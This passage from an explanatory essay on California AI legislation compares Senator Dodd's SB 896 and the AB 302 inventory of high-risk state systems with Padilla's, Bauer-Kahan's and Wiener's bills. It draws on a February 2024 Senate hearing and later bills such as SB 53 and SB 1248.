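Assembly Member Ward's AB 302, a separate transparency law passed in 2023, required the Department of Technology to inventory, by 1 September 2024, every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies were using, developing, buying or proposing to use. The department had to report the results by 1 January 2025 and must report annually until the requirement expires in 2029. The reports go to the Assembly privacy committee and the Senate Governmental Organization Committee, which Dodd chaired until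 he left office a few weeks before the first report was due.

The inventory covers the scoring systems that SB 896's disclosure rule misses. But the department would struggle to find these systems without asking the agencies that run them, and each agency must first decide whether its own system is "high-risk". The definition requires a "legal or similarly significant effect" on people, and its examples are housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice, but not unemployment benefits. An official responsible for a fraud score could reason that benefits aren't covered, or that the system doesn't count because an employee makes the final decision. The second argument would be wrong, since the definition includes systems that only assist a decision, but readers of the finished inventory wouldn't know that the official had relied on it.

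A short inventory could therefore mean that agencies use few high-risk systems, or that they recognize few of their systems as high-risk. Agencies also have some reason to read "high-risk" narrowly, because legislators are more likely to ask about a system that is listed than one that is left out. The law doesn't apply to the University of California, the Legislature or the courts.

Self-reporting works better when someone can check the reports against other records. The March 2024 purchasing guidelines provide one such record for generative AI, because the Department of Technology sees contracts before agencies sign them. The guidelines don't cover other systems, but auditors could compare the inventory of those systems with purchasing records or with complaints from people whose benefits an agency had stopped. The provisions removed from SB 896 would also have helped. A director would have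 had to approve each high-risk system, leaving a dated decision for auditors to find, and a senior manager would have had to answer for anything missing from the generative AI inventory.

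## How Dodd's position compares with those of other California legislators

On 21 February 2024, seven weeks after introducing SB 896, Dodd chaired a joint hearing on AI in the public sector with Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego. Two other Democrats with influence over AI bills, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Thomas Umberg and Scott Wiener of San Francisco, also took part. All four wanted guardrails on AI, but they emphasized different dangers.

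Dodd's committee staff listed 40 AI measures from the two-year session in *California at the Forefront* (2024), the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's background paper for the hearing. One Assembly resolution urged the federal government to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The February 2024 hearing

Dodd opened by ranking AI alongside the printing press, the industrial revolution, the computer and the internet, according to CalMatters' transcript. The only specific risk he named was that AI, without proper guardrails, could "act as a mirror by reflecting and amplifying those biases" people already have.

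Staff had made nearly the same point in the background paper, though without mentioning a mirror. They also warned that bad actors could use AI to cause harm and that AI systems could develop unintended capabilities. Dodd gave no such warning in his opening remarks. He may have been keeping them short, but his press statements on SB 896 do not mention these dangers either.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of law and computer science who testified as a witness, used Dodd's mirror metaphor to make a different point. While developing AI for the Internal Revenue Service, Ho's team had found that the agency's older systems produced racial disparities in tax audits. A state that checks AI for bias may therefore discover bias in the procedures it planned to replace.

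Padilla's opening covered more risks, including threats to national security and intellectual property. He was especially concerned about unequal access to AI and about harm to communities with little influence over the rules. He also thought the state could help address these problems as one of the world's largest buyers of technology. Ho agreed that the state could require safeguards from its vendors, but said purchasing officials would need training to know what to ask. He said buying AI is unlike buying a stapler, because an AI system can change after the sale.

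Dodd's own questions were mostly about expertise. He asked how to build AI literacy among public officials, and Ho described a federal course that had drawn 2,000 civil servants. Dodd then asked about legislators, saying that "we are jack of all trades and masters of none". Michael Karanicolas, who directed a technology law institute at UCLA, replied that legislators didn't need expertise of their own if they had experts to rely on.

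Umberg was less comfortable relying on outside experts, which he said exposed legislators to bias. He said committees needed technical experts of their own. He also described years of litigation with the software company SAP over a failed attempt to replace the state's payroll system. He said the people on SAP's side earned about three times as much as the state's employees, had many more years of experience, and "really ate our lunch". The state settled for $83 million, and Umberg said it still hadn't fixed the payroll system.

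Umberg then asked whether the Department of Technology should have an AI department, an idea close to the office Dodd had proposed in SB 313. One witness, Karanicolas, saw a need for a coordinating agency but wasn't sure it belonged in that department. The other, Ho, said the right location depended on what the agency would do.

After Addie Cooke of Google Cloud repeatedly used the word "bound" to describe chatbots suitable for government, Dodd told her, "I don't know what that means." Cooke explained that an unbound chatbot draws on the whole internet, while a bound one searches only documents that an agency has chosen. A bound chatbot could not answer a question about what Taylor Swift was doing next weekend, for example. Dodd concluded that such a system was more likely to find a credible source, which is reasonable, although a chatbot can still misread a reliable document.

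The last panel consisted of four state officials carrying out Newsom's executive order. Liana Bailey-Crimmins, the director of the Department of Technology, said the first pilot projects would use only public data and run in an environment isolated from the state's other systems. Dodd had no questions for the panel. He said he was "very impressed with the four of you" and that their work "gives us a lot of trust in what's going on".

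Members of the public were more critical of government AI. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group, described how Michigan used an algorithm that led it to wrongly accuse nearly 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud between 2013 and 2015. One woman lost her apartment after the state took back her benefits. In January 2024, about 3,000 of the accused received restitution of roughly $2,000 each.

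The Michigan case also supports a warning from Annette Bernhardt, a labor researcher at UC Berkeley, who had urged senators earlier in the hearing to consider the whole range of technologies, from simple data analytics to generative AI. By early June, SB 896 covered only generative AI.

### Bioweapons and future models

Ho told the senators that the evidence for one widely discussed danger, that chatbots could help people make biological weapons, was "paper thin and has been debunked". He said RAND, a research organization, had found that chatbots offered nothing beyond what was readily available online and made no difference to people's ability to plan an attack. He wanted companies to report harmful incidents to the government, as medical device makers do, so that officials could separate real risks from hype.

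Wiener warned against both alarmism and denial. He said legislators had waited too long on privacy and social media, and had acted too late to deal with severe harms. When Ho repeated that the bioweapons risk was low with current technology, Wiener answered that "it's not just about current technology", because models would be far more powerful within one to five years.

The two claims are compatible, since Ho was describing the models of early 2024 and Wiener was predicting what would follow. The evidence in 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. However, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) treated a newer model as reaching Anthropic's risk threshold for non-novel chemical or biological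 weapons.

Dodd took no part in this exchange.

### Whom each bill would have bound

The four senators' bills reflected their concerns, though Umberg had no major AI bill in this comparison. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was not at the hearing, wrote the main bills on discrimination by automated systems.

| Bill | Whom it bound | Harm or problem | Means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
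| SB 896 (Dodd) | State agencies | Undisclosed AI; risks of the state's own use | Labels and risk reports | Signed 29 September 2024 |
| SB 892 (Padilla) | The state and companies selling it AI services | Unsafe, intrusive or discriminatory services | Standards that vendors must meet to win contracts | Not enacted |
| SB 893 (Padilla) | State agencies | A few companies' control of AI resources | A public research hub | Not enacted |
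| AB 331 and AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) | Developers and users of automated decision tools | Discrimination | Impact assessments and notice to the people affected | Not enacted |
| SB 1047 (Wiener) | Developers of the most expensive models; operators of large computing clusters | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Safety protocols, audits and lawsuits by the attorney general | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |

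Senator Steve Padilla's two bills were closest to Dodd's. SB 892 would have barred the state, from August 2025, from signing a contract for AI services unless the provider met standards for safety, privacy and nondiscrimination. Dodd's SB 896 at that stage required only purchasing guidelines, which the Assembly later cut. Padilla also criticized the industry much more harshly than Dodd did. In the press release *Senator Padilla Introduces Artificial Intelligence Package*, he blamed the harms of social media on "trusting tech titans to act responsibly" and warned against letting a few billionaires run AI without oversight.

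SB 893 would have created a research hub to give universities access to computing power and data they couldn't afford. An Assembly committee approved it 11–0 on 2 July 2024 and sent it to Appropriations, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024). Dodd's bill, SB 896, went to the same committee and became law, but SB 893 did not.

Bauer-Kahan began from much the same principles as Dodd. She introduced AB 331 on 30 January 2023, the same day Dodd introduced his resolution endorsing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The law firm Troutman Pepper described the first version as about a paragraph long, with aims that match four of the Blueprint's five principles. Bauer-Kahan later turned the bill into a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file.

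Its 2024 successor, AB 2930, would have required companies to assess their decision tools every year and give the results to the state's Civil Rights Department on request. CalMatters reported that the bill was still awaiting a vote in the last week of August. It did not pass before the session ended.

An example makes the differences clearer. Suppose a company sells a program for scoring applications to both a state agency and a bank:

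- SB 896 would require nothing of either buyer, because the program produces scores and is not generative AI.
- SB 892 would apply to the sale to the agency, if the program counted as an AI service, but not to the sale to the bank.
- AB 2930 would require the company and the bank to assess the program for discrimination, and the bank to tell applicants that it was using it.
- SB 1047 would probably not apply, because such a program costs far less than $100 million to train.

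Of these bills, only Bauer-Kahan's would have covered the mortgage decisions that worried Dodd in 2023.

### Dodd's support for SB 1047

Wiener's bill differed most from Dodd's. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times as many as any model that existed in mid-2024. Under the final version, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model and be able to shut it down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, much as Ho had recommended. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects the bill's texts and analyses.

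The bill came before Dodd's committee on 23 April 2024. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener described it as a requirement for basic safety testing. If a test showed that a model might shut down the power grid, he said, its developer should take steps to prevent that. He stressed that the bill didn't require a government license, the kind of rule Ho had attacked in February.

Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's terms were vague and that developers could be liable even if someone else bypassed a model's safeguards. He wanted the state to wait for federal safety standards.

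Dodd missed much of this because he left partway through Wiener's presentation to present a bill in another committee. He was back by the end of the discussion, when he told Wiener, "Obviously we've got to have guardrails," thanked him for his amendments, and recommended an aye vote.

These few words are evidence that Dodd supported legal duties for private developers, which none of his own bills imposed. But they don't show which danger persuaded him. He had used "guardrails" in February when talking about bias, and in April he didn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or the power grid.

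Scott Wilk, the committee's Republican vice chair, had abstained in the Judiciary Committee three weeks earlier, while Umberg voted yes (Plural Policy, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024). Wilk said that much of the subject had been over his head, but that he had since been reading about AI and now considered it potentially very dangerous. "I really would rather err on the side of safety than innovation", he said.

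The committee approved the bill 11–0 that day. Dodd had just recommended a yes vote, so he was almost certainly one of the eleven. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists later Senate votes of 32–1 on 21 May and 30–9 on 29 August, when senators accepted the Assembly's changes. These totals don't show how Dodd voted on the floor, and even two yes votes would not show his reasons.

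The August vote was also on a substantially different bill. The Assembly had removed a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with a statement of compliance to the attorney general. Dodd's April remarks are not evidence of what he thought of those changes.

Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day he signed Dodd's SB 896. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 singled out large, expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

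### Bills since Dodd left office

Wiener succeeded with a more modest bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Like SB 896, it relies mostly on disclosure, but it applies to the companies building AI.

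Senator Jerry McNerney took up a problem closer to Dodd's. His SB 833, as introduced in 2025, would require human oversight when state agencies use AI in critical infrastructure, including transportation, energy, communications and emergency services, according to his office's *AI Bills Incoming*. Dodd's SB 896 requires an analysis of threats to infrastructure, but no such oversight.

Christopher Cabaldon, who succeeded Dodd in the 3rd district, proposed a stronger protection for people who apply for benefits or professional licenses. His SB 1248 would prohibit state agencies from rejecting an application based solely on an automated decision system. Dodd's rule requires disclosure but does not prohibit such rejections. SB 1248 had cleared two Senate committees when Melhado reported on it in 2026 in *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails for agencies' AI*.

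An employee who approved every rejection the software proposed might satisfy Cabaldon's bill without giving applicants any real protection.

It also met opposition that SB 896 had avoided. Three labor organizations opposed it, including SEIU California, which complained that lawmakers hadn't consulted enough and that the bill could interfere with contract negotiations. Cabaldon replied that agencies were already using automated systems and would continue to do so without the Legislature's oversight.

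### Starting with the state's own use

There are good reasons to regulate government first, as Dodd's bills did. People can often change banks, but they can't get California unemployment benefits from another state. Karanicolas argued at the February hearing that government should meet higher standards of transparency and ethics than private companies because its uses of AI affect human rights more. The Michigan case shows that a government can do serious damage with software that poses no threat of mass casualties.

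Rules for agencies are also easier to pass, because the Legislature already has authority over agencies. SB 896 had no registered opposition, while the Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and several other industry associations opposed SB 1047. Although SB 896 is narrower, it may protect more people because it became law and the governor vetoed SB 1047.

The objection to this approach is that it places no requirements on developers, who choose the training data, decide how much to test a model, and release it to millions of people who may never contact a state agency. Labeling an agency's chatbot does not change those decisions. Karanicolas himself called disclosure "necessary as a first step" but not a sufficient solution, and Ho warned that only a few self-interested companies had the information needed to describe AI's risks.

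Dodd's SB 896 and Wiener's SB 1047 both addressed threats to the power grid. Under Dodd's law, state officials analyze the threat and advise the governor. Wiener's bill would have required the developer of a covered model to look for dangerous capabilities and address them before release. Officials can prepare utilities for an attack, but they can't fix a model they don't control, and they may learn about its capabilities only after its release.

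Padilla's purchasing standards were a possible compromise, since companies that wanted to keep the state's business might have improved their products for all customers. That would depend on officials who could judge whether a vendor had met the standards, and Umberg's experience with the payroll system suggests that the state might struggle to find such officials. A developer with no state contracts could also ignore the standards.
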